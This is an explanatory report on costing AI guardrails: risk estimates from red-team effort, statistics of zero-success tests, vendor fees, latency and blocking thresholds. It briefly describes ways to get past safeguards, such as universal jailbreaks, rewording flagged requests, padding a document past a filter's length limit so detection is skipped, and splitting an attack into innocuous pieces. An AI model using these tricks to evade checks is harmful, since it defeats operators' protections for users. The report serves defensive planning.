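The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then, so a count of broken systems would have shown no progress. The hours needed to break a system are more informative, but they don't directly measure losses. The institute warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the test doesn't check whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. It also expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

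For ordinary crime, an operator can compare the attacker's effort with the reward. If a fraudster values an hour at $30, a trick that takes 10 minutes to find costs $5, and a single $120 refund more than repays it. A trick that takes 7 hours costs $210, so the fraudster needs two refunds to profit, or five if the retailer limits each refund to $50. Once found, the trick takes almost no effort to reuse, and the fraudster may share or sell it. Making tricks slower to find is therefore worth much more to a retailer that notices repeated fraud quickly.

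### Turning red-team effort into an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could convert testers' hours into expected harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example is an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines novices as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

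1. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get useful answers while the safeguards are running. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. The result for each tester is a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost. Actual bans would interrupt the test, so testers only learn when they would have been banned. A separate team measures how hard it is to get around the identity checks and open a new account.
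4. The developer combines the curves into E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.
5. The specialists estimate the number of attempts a year, the damage from each success, and how long people are willing to keep trying. They also estimate the chance of success after any given time, both with no assistant and with an unprotected one.
6. The developer adds the evasion time to the time that an unprotected assistant would require. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them.

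The last step gives the chance of success with safeguards, p_post, from the chance without them, p_pre:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The yearly risk is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. To find the risk that the assistant adds, the developer subtracts the risk with no assistant from the risk with the protected one.

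Suppose evading the safeguards takes as long as the useful work, so an attacker gets as much done in eight weeks with the protected assistant as in four weeks with an unprotected one. Suppose also that two weeks with an unprotected assistant is too little time for the attack to succeed.

| Time a person will spend | Share of people | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with protected assistant |
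|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 8 weeks | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 16 weeks | 20% | 4% | 15% | 6% |
| Weighted average | | 1.1% | 5.8% | 1.8% |

With 20 attempts a year and $1 million of damage per success, the expected annual loss is $220,000 with no assistant, $1.16 million with an unprotected one and $360,000 with a protected one. The safeguards are therefore worth $800,000 a year before subtracting their cost, though the protected assistant still adds $140,000 a year to the expected loss compared with having no assistant. In this example, the safeguards work because people run out of patience, although an attack always remains possible.

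Clymer and colleagues also want testing to continue after release, and they want the developer to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the forecast risk exceeds the limit. In their example simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, but the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because most harmful projects still need time to finish.

### How well the assumptions hold

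Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions and acknowledge that some are false, but argue that a developer can choose parameter values cautious enough to compensate. Some of the assumptions are much harder to defend than others.

The model assumes a fixed number of independent attempts a year. A published jailbreak violates both parts of this assumption, because the number of attempts and their success rate then rise together. The simulation includes the higher success rate but keeps the number of attempts constant, so it probably overstates how long the developer has to respond.

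The model also assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. A sensible attacker would skip the hardest requests to get answered, or take them to a weaker language model. Testers who work through the whole set would overestimate the attacker's effort. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by letting testers start with the easiest requests.

In the model, the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attacker needs. This leaves out people who give up because they fear the company will report them, and counting them would make the safeguards more valuable than estimated. It also leaves out any money or equipment the assistant helps an attacker save, which would raise the risk.

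The comparison with "no assistant" needs care when other models are available. If a novice can get equally good help from a competitor's poorly protected model, the chance of success is 5.8% in every column of the example, and the safeguards prevent none of the harm to the public. They may still protect the developer from legal claims, but losses from those claims need a separate estimate.

The developer also has to learn about a jailbreak before it can start the one-month repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. If the risk takes three months to exceed the limit and a repair takes one, the developer has two months to discover the jailbreak. It is less likely to do so in time when outside researchers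 don't report what they find.

For most operators, the biggest difficulty is how quickly misuse can happen. In the model, a misuse attempt takes more than two weeks of work, and Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. Refund fraud can take minutes. The retailer can still compare attackers' effort with their patience, but a month's delay before fixing a known trick would be far too long.

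### What zero successes can prove

Strong defenses create a statistical problem, because testers may find no successful attacks at all. This doesn't mean that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The upper limit is about 3% after 100 trials with no successes and about 0.1% after 3,000. One success in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n. Timm and colleagues give a higher limit of 3.7% for zero errors in 100 cases because they use a two-sided range, which leaves only 2.5% above the limit.

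These limits are less reassuring when attackers can try repeatedly. After 300 failed test attacks, the success rate could still be 1% per try, which would give an attacker with 100 tries a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is no more than about 10%, the operator would need to run roughly 3,000 independent test attacks and see them all fail.

Testing a defense against 3,000 rewordings of ten attack ideas provides less evidence than 3,000 independent trials would. If all ten ideas fail for the same reason, the test shows little about whether an eleventh would succeed. Timm and colleagues address a similar problem in their cost estimates by measuring how many techniques their successful attacks share and counting each near-duplicate as less than one full discovery.

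The rule also applies only to the kind of attack that testers sampled. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of techniques on Claude Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak, so up to about 0.3% of such combinations could still work. Their techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, 0.3% of which is at least 300,000. Other kinds of attack, including adaptive ones, could succeed more often.

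Comparing two defenses takes even more trials. Testers need about 4,700 attempts against each defense to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the attack success rate from 1% to 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level. Replaying the same attacks against both reduces that number but has the weakness of any fixed set of attacks. An operator with a small budget may learn more by testing whether a defense stops the few attacks that would cost it the most.

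### Discounting a vendor's score

The retailer from the earlier examples loses $36,000 a year to 300 fraudulent refunds. A vendor offers a guardrail with a benchmark detection rate of 95%, which suggests it would save $34,200 a year. The retailer can replace that figure with its own estimate in six steps. The test results below are invented.

1. Ask the vendor what the benchmark contains, which false-positive rate goes with the score, and whether the vendor used the same prompts to develop the product. Reject a score that comes without a false-positive rate.
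2. Test the guardrail on attacks that succeed now, at the threshold the retailer would really use. This excludes attempts that the model or another control already stops. The guardrail flags 180 of last year's 300 fraudulent claims, or 60%.
3. Let testers adapt. They take 60 of the flagged claims and reword each one as often as a real customer could, seeing only what a customer would see. They get 20 through, so 67% stay blocked.
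4. Subtract the losses that move to another route. In a short trial, a quarter of the blocked fraudsters get their refund by telephone, which leaves 75%. Fraudsters who leave for another shop still count as a saving to this retailer.
5. Multiply the shares: 0.60 × 0.67 × 0.75 ≈ 30%. The guardrail prevents about 90 losses a year, worth $10,800. If one success would do most of the damage, as with a data leak, compare the chance of at least one success before and after instead.
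6. Put a range on the result. With only 60 claims in the adaptive test, the share that stays blocked could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 77%. That alone puts the saving between about $8,800 and $12,500.

At $15,000 a year, the guardrail would seem well worth buying based on the vendor's score, but it would lose money according to the retailer's estimate. That estimate also becomes less accurate as fraudsters learn what the guardrail blocks, so the retailer should repeat the adaptive test before each renewal, and sooner if successful claims start to rise.

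## Counting compute, fees and waiting time

The retailer's guardrail would prevent about $10,800 of refund fraud a year, so the retailer needs to know what the guardrail would cost. Fees are the easiest cost to find because cloud providers publish them, but providers charge in different units. The time people spend waiting for a check can also cost more than the check itself.

### Converting price lists to one unit

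Dollars per 1,000 requests is a convenient common unit. Suppose each request has a 2,000-character prompt and a 3,000-character answer, and the guardrail processes both.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) charges for Bedrock Guardrails by the text unit, which holds up to 1,000 characters. Content filters, which check for harmful material and prompt attacks, cost $0.15 per 1,000 units according to its price list, *Amazon Bedrock*.

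Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety uses a "text record" of the same size. Turbo360's *AI Content Safety*, a guide from a cost-management vendor, gives a price of $0.38 per 1,000 records, and LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* uses the same figure in a sample configuration. Microsoft's *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane* confirms the record size but says prices vary with the customer's agreement, the purchase date and exchange rates, so an operator should check the $0.38 price in Microsoft's calculator.

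Google Cloud's *Model Armor* lists a price of $0.10 per million tokens after the first 2 million each month. A token is about four characters, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*.

| Service | Use per 1,000 requests | Price | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails, one policy | 5,000 text units | $0.15 per 1,000 | $0.75 |
| Azure AI Content Safety, one feature | 5,000 text records | $0.38 per 1,000 | $1.90 |
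| Model Armor | 1.25 million tokens | $0.10 per million | about $0.13 |

The Bedrock figure covers one policy, or type of check. Blocking the operator's list of forbidden topics adds $0.75 and filtering personal information adds $0.50, so all three cost $2.00. Simple word filters are free. An operator that already subscribes to Google's Security Command Center may pay nothing extra for Model Armor, because some subscriptions include 3 billion tokens a month, enough for 2.4 million of these requests.

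AWS and Microsoft bill a 200-character message as a full unit, while Google charges for about 50 tokens. One Bedrock policy therefore costs 30 times as much as Model Armor for 200-character messages, compared with six times as much for full 1,000-character texts.

An operator can also save money by running fewer checks. In June 2026, AWS began selling its checks separately through a new interface. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) lists the interface as available in seven regions. The prompt attack check costs $0.08 per 1,000 units through this interface, so running it on the prompt alone costs $0.16 per 1,000 requests.

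Prices also depend on location. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* for its separate European Sovereign Cloud lists content filters at about €0.259 per 1,000 text units. That would be 72% above the standard price even if a euro were worth only a dollar. For China, Microsoft's *Azure AI Services* lists ¥10.18 per 1,000 calls of up to 1,024 characters each, falling to ¥4.07 at the highest volumes. The example request needs five calls, so 1,000 requests cost between ¥20 and ¥51.

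Old estimates are unreliable because prices have fallen quickly. AWS cut its content filter price by 80% in December 2024 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024). Azure's service launched at $0.75 per 1,000 records (Zarfati, *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*, 2023), about twice its current price.

### Long texts and repeated checks

Guardrails also limit how much text they read at once. Azure accepts up to 10,000 characters per call, so LiteLLM's software splits longer texts and sends each piece separately. Model Armor's filter for jailbreaks and prompt injection reads up to 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters. If it finds nothing in a longer text, it reports that it skipped detection, according to Google Cloud. If an operator's software treats "skipped" as "safe", attackers can avoid the check by padding a document. The software should split or reject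 texts over the limit instead.

Agents can multiply the bill because they often resend their growing context to the model at every step. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* warns that this repetition can raise costs and delays in coding tools. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps, each adding 2,000 characters. Checking only the new text uses 60 text units per task, while checking the whole context every time uses 2 + 4 + … + 60 = 930, which raises the fee for 1,000 tasks from $9 to about $140.

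Checking only new text can miss an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. A reasonable compromise is to check new text at every step and the full context before any risky action. Turbo360 also suggests storing the results for identical texts, so that the operator doesn't pay to check them again. Those stored results should expire, since the provider may later improve the guardrail.

### Comparing the fee with the model's own call

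A $0.75 fee can be trivial or substantial, depending on which model the defense protects. The example request has a 500-token prompt and a 750-token answer, assuming four characters per token. The table uses AWS's US prices for three models in OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 family.

| Protected model | Model cost per 1,000 requests | Bedrock adds | Azure adds | Model Armor adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $27.50 | 3% | 7% | 0.5% |
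| GPT-5.6 Terra | $11.00 | 7% | 17% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.10 | 68% | 173% | 11% |

Actual percentages will often be lower, because system prompts and hidden reasoning add to the model's cost and the guardrail may not process them. A guardrail can be worth buying even when the percentage is high. The Azure filter more than doubles the cost of a Luna call, but it is worth its fee if it prevents more than $1.90 of loss per 1,000 requests.

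Providers also differ in what they charge for blocked requests. If Bedrock blocks a prompt, the customer pays for the check but not the model call, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. Azure charges for both, according to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*. The difference is usually small. If a guardrail blocks 1% of prompts, avoiding those model calls saves about 28 cents per 1,000 requests with Sol and about a cent with Luna.

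Default settings can have a larger effect. In *Agent playground billing with an outrageous unexpected charge* (noirot, 2025), a Microsoft customer reported a €10 charge after about ten exchanges with test agents. The platform had turned on a safety evaluation by default, which cost about €20 per million tokens, compared with about €3 for the model itself. This is a single complaint, and a Microsoft moderator later explained how to turn the evaluation off. Checking the bill after a small trial run would reveal a charge like this before launch.

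### Running a guardrail on rented or owned hardware

An operator can also run its own guardrail model. The compute cost is then:

Cost per 1,000 requests = hourly hardware cost × 1,000 / requests handled per hour

AWS's rates for hosting a customer's own model give a realistic hourly cost. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, needs two hosting units at $0.05718 a minute each. That comes to $6.86 an hour, or about $60,000 for a year of continuous use.

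| Requests per hour | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| 114 (a million a year) | $60 |
| 3,600 | $1.91 |
| 9,150 | $0.75 |
| 54,900 | $0.125 |

At these rates, the operator needs about 9,150 requests an hour to match the cost of one Bedrock policy and about 54,900 to match that of Model Armor, assuming one copy can handle that many.

Idle capacity explains most of the difference, because the operator pays for the full hour even if few requests arrive. The operator also needs enough capacity for the busiest minutes. If peak traffic is five times the average, at least 80% of a fixed set of machines is idle on average. AWS shuts down a hosted copy and stops charging for it after five minutes without requests, but the next user may wait tens of seconds while the copy restarts.

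Batching, which means processing several requests together, lowers the cost on busy systems. Suppose a guardrail model needs 0.1 seconds to check one request or 0.2 seconds to check 16 together. Batching raises its capacity from 10 requests a second to 80, and at full load the cost falls from $0.19 per 1,000 requests to about $0.02. But each check takes longer, and requests must wait for a batch to fill. If ten requests arrive each second, the first request in a batch of 16 waits 1.5 seconds for the last. An operator with light traffic should therefore use small batches and accept a higher cost per check.

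Paying per token for a shared open model avoids paying for idle hardware. AWS lists GPT OSS Safeguard 20B, an OpenAI model that checks text against a written policy, at $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. With a 1,000-token policy and a 200-token verdict, checking both parts of the example request in one call costs about $0.20 per 1,000 requests.

Activation probes can cost even less to run, but an operator that rents a closed model usually can't reach the internal signals they read.

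### How placement affects delay

A check of the same length can delay users by very different amounts, depending on where it runs. Microsoft calculates a model's response time as follows:

Total time = time to first token + (time between tokens × tokens generated)

Suppose the first token takes 0.5 seconds and the rest arrive 0.01 seconds apart. A 750-token answer then takes about 8 seconds. If the application streams the answer, displaying text as the model produces it, users can start reading after half a second. The table shows the effect of adding a 0.5-second check.

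| Placement of the check | First words appear | Answer is complete |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.5 s | 8.0 s |
| On the prompt, before the model starts | 1.0 s | 8.5 s |
| On the prompt, while the model works | 0.5 s | 8.0 s |
| On the streamed answer, in 50-token pieces | 1.5 s | 8.5 s |
| On the whole answer, before display | 8.5 s | 8.5 s |
| On the answer, after display | 0.5 s | 8.0 s |

Before the model starts, the check simply adds its own time. It can make blocked requests faster, though, because the model never runs.

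When the guardrail check and the model call run in parallel, the user waits for whichever takes longer. Writer, an AI platform company, describes a version that holds the response until the check finishes. The operator pays for the model call even if the check blocks the request. An agent's tools must also wait for the check, or the agent could issue a refund before the check is complete.

For the streamed answer, the model takes about a second to produce the first 50 tokens, and the check takes another half-second. The model keeps writing during the later checks, so only the last one delays the end of the answer. If the model had to pause for each of the 15 pieces, the checks would add 7.5 seconds. By default, Bedrock holds each piece until its check finishes, as AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains.

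The size of the pieces affects delay and cost. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails* notes that smaller pieces allow faster rejection but may need more guardrail calls. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters, so a 3,000-character answer needs 60 checks. If AWS rounds each check up to a full text unit, checking 1,000 answers costs $9.00 instead of $0.45.

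Checking text after it is displayed removes the delay but lets users see some harmful text. Microsoft's asynchronous filter works this way and signals a violation within about 1,000 characters, which the model in this example produces in 2.5 seconds. An operator might accept this exposure for insults, but the signal comes too late for a leaked password.

AI SDK's troubleshooting page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* includes users' advice to switch to the asynchronous filter when answers arrive slowly and in big chunks. A developer who follows that advice should lower their estimate of how much loss the filter prevents.

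### Slow cases and long tasks

Operators should measure delay on harmless traffic, because an average that includes attacks can be misleading. zihaoliu's *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, a March 2026 test of guardrail libraries, found that one library added about 0.6 to 0.96 seconds to harmless requests but answered direct attacks slightly faster than the unprotected model. Attacks made up about half of the test set, so the overall median of 0.44 seconds understates the delay for ordinary users.

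A comparison should also include the slowest cases, usually measured by the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of checks finish. Bedrock evaluates a prompt against its policies in parallel, so the slowest policy determines the wait. Suppose each of five policies takes more than two seconds on 1% of requests, independently of the others. Then at least one policy will be that slow on about 4.9% of requests (1 − 0.99^5). An agent that runs 30 such five-policy checks during a task has a 78% chance of at least one slow check.

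Ordinary delays add up as well. If an agent makes 30 tool calls and waits 0.7 seconds for a check before each one, the task takes 21 seconds longer. Checking each result at the same speed would bring the total delay to 42 seconds.

The operator can often avoid most of this delay by making only consequential actions wait for their checks. Suppose 25 of the 30 calls are lookups in the operator's own database that take at least 0.7 seconds each. If their checks run during the lookups, only the other five calls wait, and the added delay falls to 3.5 seconds. Starting a web request before its check finishes is riskier, because the request itself can carry stolen data out.

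Long documents can cause the same problem within a single check. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes gateway software that splits text into pieces of up to 10,000 characters and checks them one after another. A 100,000-character document needs at least ten calls, so the check takes about four seconds if each call takes 0.4 seconds. The software limits the time for each call but not the total.

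The operator also has to decide what happens when a check takes too long. By default, API7's software blocks the request, so legitimate requests are refused when their checks are slow. Letting the request through instead risks missing an attack, and an attacker might cause the timeout deliberately.

### Putting a price on waiting

The simplest way to price waiting time is to multiply the total delay by an hourly value of time. A half-second delay on each of a million requests adds up to 500,000 seconds, or about 139 hours. At $30 an hour, that costs about $4,170, or $4.17 per 1,000 requests, which is more than five times the fee for one Bedrock policy.

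This works best for employees, whose time the operator pays for. Even then, it counts a million half-second waits as 139 hours of lost work, which is questionable because people can rarely use a spare half-second. For a longer wait, such as 21 seconds, the formula overstates the loss if the employee does other work in the meantime and may understate it if the employee loses concentration.

A retailer doesn't pay for its customers' time, but it loses money if they give up and leave. Experiments can measure the effect of delays more directly. Jake Brutlag of Google reported in 2009 that delaying search results by 0.1 to 0.4 seconds reduced searches per user by 0.2% to 0.6%. If a half-second delay reduced use of the retailer's agent by 0.6%, the retailer would lose 6,000 of a million requests. The $4,170 estimate would then be right only if each lost request was worth about $0.70. That value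 is plausible for a shopping assistant but probably far too high for a free information service.

Search users expect results almost immediately, while chatbot users often wait several seconds, so the old percentages may not apply to chatbots. Speed tests such as zihaoliu's measure how long the software takes but don't show how many users leave. Before buying a guardrail, the retailer can test the effect of a delay by adding half a second for a random half of its customers and comparing the two groups' sales.

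A small effect can be expensive but hard to detect. Suppose each customer makes one request, 3% of customers normally buy something, and the delay lowers this to 2.9%. At a profit of $20 per sale, the retailer loses $20 per 1,000 customers, nearly five times the $4.17 estimate. But the retailer would need about 450,000 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing a three-second delay would take only about 11,500 per group if the loss grows in proportion to the delay, which it may not.

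Most operators will therefore have to use a wide range for the cost of waiting, perhaps from nothing to $20 per 1,000 requests for this retailer. They can often reduce the delay without settling on a figure for its cost. If waiting time is valued at $30 an hour, running a half-second prompt check alongside the model instead of before it could save up to $4,170 per million requests. Switching from Azure's filter to Model Armor would save about $1,775 in fees.

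## Counting false refusals and setting the blocking threshold

False refusals affect fewer people than waiting time, which affects everyone who uses a guarded system. But the people whose requests are wrongly blocked can still greatly outnumber the attackers, because almost all traffic is harmless.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a deployment receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. A guardrail with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 95 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

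The share of harmful items in all traffic, here 1 in 10,000, is the base rate. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a flagged item is harmful:

P(harmful | flagged) = πD / (πD + (1 − π)A)

Here π is the base rate, D the detection rate and A the false-positive rate. Better detection hardly changes the share of flags that are correct. Perfect detection would raise it from 0.94% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 8.7%.

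Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made this argument about software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. In its example, a site produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. Even software that flagged all 20 would need a false-positive rate of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 0.1%, only about 2% would be real. Citing research on plant operators, Axelsson expected staff to stop trusting the alarms well before the share of real ones fell that low.

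A guardrail that blocks automatically takes effect even if nobody reviews its flags, but its mistakes affect users directly. For stronger measures, such as closing an account, the operator can wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the software useless. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker and flags are independent, one flag from the guardrail above raises the chance that a user is an attacker to about 1%, a second to 47% and a third to 99%. Flags may not be independent, though, since a customer who often asks about pesticides could collect three without doing anything wrong.

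### What a false refusal costs

A customer whose request the guardrail blocks may reword it, contact support, give up or leave for good. The retailer can estimate how often each happens and what it costs. The figures here are assumptions, which an operator should replace with figures from its own records.

| What the customer does | Share of false refusals | Cost each time | Contribution to the average |
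|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords the request and succeeds | 60% | $0.10 | $0.06 |
| Contacts support | 25% | $6 | $1.50 |
| Abandons the task | 14% | $6 | $0.84 |
| Stops using the retailer | 1% | $160 | $1.60 |
| Average cost | | | $4.00 |

The rarest outcome accounts for 40% of the cost, so it needs the most careful estimate. The retailer should also count only the costs the refusal caused, since some customers would have called support or left anyway.

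The 9,999 false refusals cost $4 each, or about $40 per 1,000 requests, compared with a fee of $0.75 for one Bedrock policy. Blocking the 95 detected attacks would have to save the retailer an average of more than $421 per attack to cover that cost. An attempt at refund fraud costs the retailer only $6 on average, because 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $120.

### How users react to refusals

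People who receive refusals tend to make different requests from other users, so comparing the two groups can be misleading. Because models' answers are partly random, the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared how often users sent another message in each case. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and traffic with enough data, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

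A simple comparison suggested a drop of 21 points for Koala-13B, an older open model. Adjusting for the content of the requests reduced the drop to about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

Continuing the conversation after a refusal isn't always a good sign either. In one set of risky conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

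The retailer can't use these results to fill in its table because they cover risky requests rather than confirmed false refusals, come from research platforms, and measure whether a conversation continued rather than whether a customer left. An operator can apply the method to its own logs, at a labeling cost of about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. But the method needs random variation, which a separate filter doesn't provide if it always gives the same verdict on the same text. The operator could instead let through a random sample of flagged requests that could do little harm, then compare those customers with the ones it blocked.

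Refusals also win less often than ordinary answers when users compare models directly. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, refusals for technical reasons 16% and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. The penalty was smaller for clearly sensitive requests and for more detailed refusals. Users give up nothing by voting, however, so their votes are weak evidence that they would change providers.

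*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses similar data to estimate that stricter moderation by proprietary models lets lower-quality open models compete for risky requests. Some of the business lost this way comes from people whom the guardrail blocked correctly, so the retailer should leave that part out of its $4 estimate.

### The threshold rule

An operator should block a request when the expected cost of allowing it exceeds the expected cost of blocking it:

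p × M > (1 − p) × F

Here p is the chance that the request is harmful, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false refusal. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > F / (F + M)

M is the average loss from letting an attack continue, so it accounts for the chance that the model or another control stops the attack. For refund fraud, M is $6 and F is $4, so the retailer should block a claim only if the chance of fraud exceeds 40%. For instructions hidden in a file, M is 0.5% of $1.36 million, or $6,800. This lowers the threshold to about 0.06%, so the retailer should block files on much weaker suspicion than refund claims.

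A guardrail's score may not be the right probability to use. Suppose that half the items in a test set were attacks, and that 90% of the items with a certain score were attacks. If only 1 in 10,000 real requests is an attack, a request with that score has about a 0.09% chance of being one.

The operator can avoid this problem by comparing measured error rates. The expected cost per item is:

C = π(1 − D)M + (1 − π)AF

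Lowering the threshold slightly increases detection by dD and false positives by dA. This saves πM × dD and costs (1 − π)F × dA. The best threshold is where the two are equal:

dD/dA = (1 − π)F / (πM)

The left side is the slope of the curve that plots detection against false positives.

Suppose customers attach 100,000 files a year and 40 contain attacks. The required slope is (0.9996 × $4) / (0.0004 × $6,800), or about 1.5. Detection must therefore rise by at least 1.5 percentage points for each point added to the false positive rate. The rates below are invented.

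| Setting | False positives | Detection | Slope from the previous setting | Yearly cost of misses | Yearly cost of false refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.5% | 60% | 120 | $108,800 | $2,000 | $110,800 |
| Medium | 2% | 80% | 13.3 | $54,400 | $8,000 | $62,400 |
| Strict | 5% | 90% | 3.3 | $27,200 | $20,000 | $47,200 |
| Very strict | 15% | 95% | 0.5 | $13,600 | $60,000 | $73,600 |

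The strict setting is cheapest, because moving to the very strict setting adds only 0.5 points of detection per point of false positives. If attacks rose to 400 a year, the required slope would fall to about 0.15 and the very strict setting would be cheapest. An operator should be ready to tighten its thresholds when a new attack spreads.

### Default thresholds and vendors' settings

Developers often choose thresholds without considering costs. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses the Youden index, which means choosing the threshold that maximizes the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. At that threshold, the slope of the ROC curve is 1. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, this choice is right only if a miss costs about 10,000 times as much as a false refusal.

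*FlexGuard* (2026) scores risk from 0 to 100 and offers cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement. If the operator has labeled examples, the default is to choose the cut-off with the best F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. F1 ignores costs, and it depends on how many harmful examples the operator happened to include.

Some guardrails offer almost no choice of threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested one that reasons in text before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. With its false-positive rate capped at 1%, the guardrail kept only about a tenth of its detection rate. Buyers should ask for detection rates at several false-positive rates they could accept.

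The same cost comparison works between products. *Safety-Flag* (2026) uses an equivalent formula and finds that the cheapest moderation model changes with the base rate and the relative cost of a miss. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, by Unit 42 of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, shows how large the differences between products can be. In early 2025, Unit 42 tested three unnamed cloud platforms at their strictest settings on 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 known jailbreaks.

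| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked at input | Jailbreaks blocked at input | Harmful answers to jailbreaks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 53% | 5 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 91% | 0 |
| 3 | 13.1% | 92% | 0 |

Choosing Platform 3 over Platform 2 adds 1.6 percentage points of detection and 12.5 percentage points of false positives, a slope of 0.13. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a cost of $4 per false refusal, Platform 3 is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than about $307,000. Even this calculation overstates Platform 3's benefit, because the model gave no harmful answer to any jailbreak that Platform 2 missed.

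The false-positive rates depend heavily on the test prompts. Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were math questions, which the retailer's customers would rarely ask. An operator should measure false positives on a sample of its own traffic.

### Alternatives to blocking

An operator can also respond to a suspicious request with a warning, a limited answer or a second check. A warning that needs no reply interrupts users less than an approval prompt, but attackers can ignore it, so it is mainly useful against careless mistakes.

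Limited answers seem to annoy users much less than refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated several kinds of response. An answer with general information but no usable detail lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave a reason or suggested a safer topic fell in between. The participants rated prewritten answers while playing assigned roles, so the results are better for ranking responses than for estimating their dollar cost. The limited answers were also deliberately vague and did not mention that anything was missing. A customer could mistake such an answer for complete advice, so the retailer should say what it has left out, even if that makes the answer less popular.

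This approach suits the retailer's harmful-advice scenario, where harm costs $30,000 a year over 20,000 risky questions, or $1.50 per question. Blocking every risky question at $4 each would cost more than the harm. A limited answer that removed 80% of the risk would save $1.20 per question, so it would be worthwhile if the lost usefulness cost less than $1.20. The equivalent for a suspicious file is to let the agent read it with its tools turned off.

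If the retailer does refuse, giving a reason may help, but perhaps only when refusals are rare. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 people each rated 18 responses. When two of the 18 were refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 could have been due to chance. The reasons given were about missing or conflicting information, so the results may not apply to safety refusals. Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. An operator that judged its guardrail by satisfaction alone could therefore end up allowing harmful answers.

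A second check can reduce false refusals without letting every suspicious item through. If a perfect check costs c per item, it is the cheapest response when:

c/M < p < 1 − c/F

If each staff review costs $1, the retailer should review any file with between about a 0.015% and a 75% chance of being an attack. Adding staff review also changes the best threshold for the first check. At the very strict setting, staff would review about 15,000 files and the total cost would be about $28,600, compared with $47,200 for automatic blocking at the strict setting.

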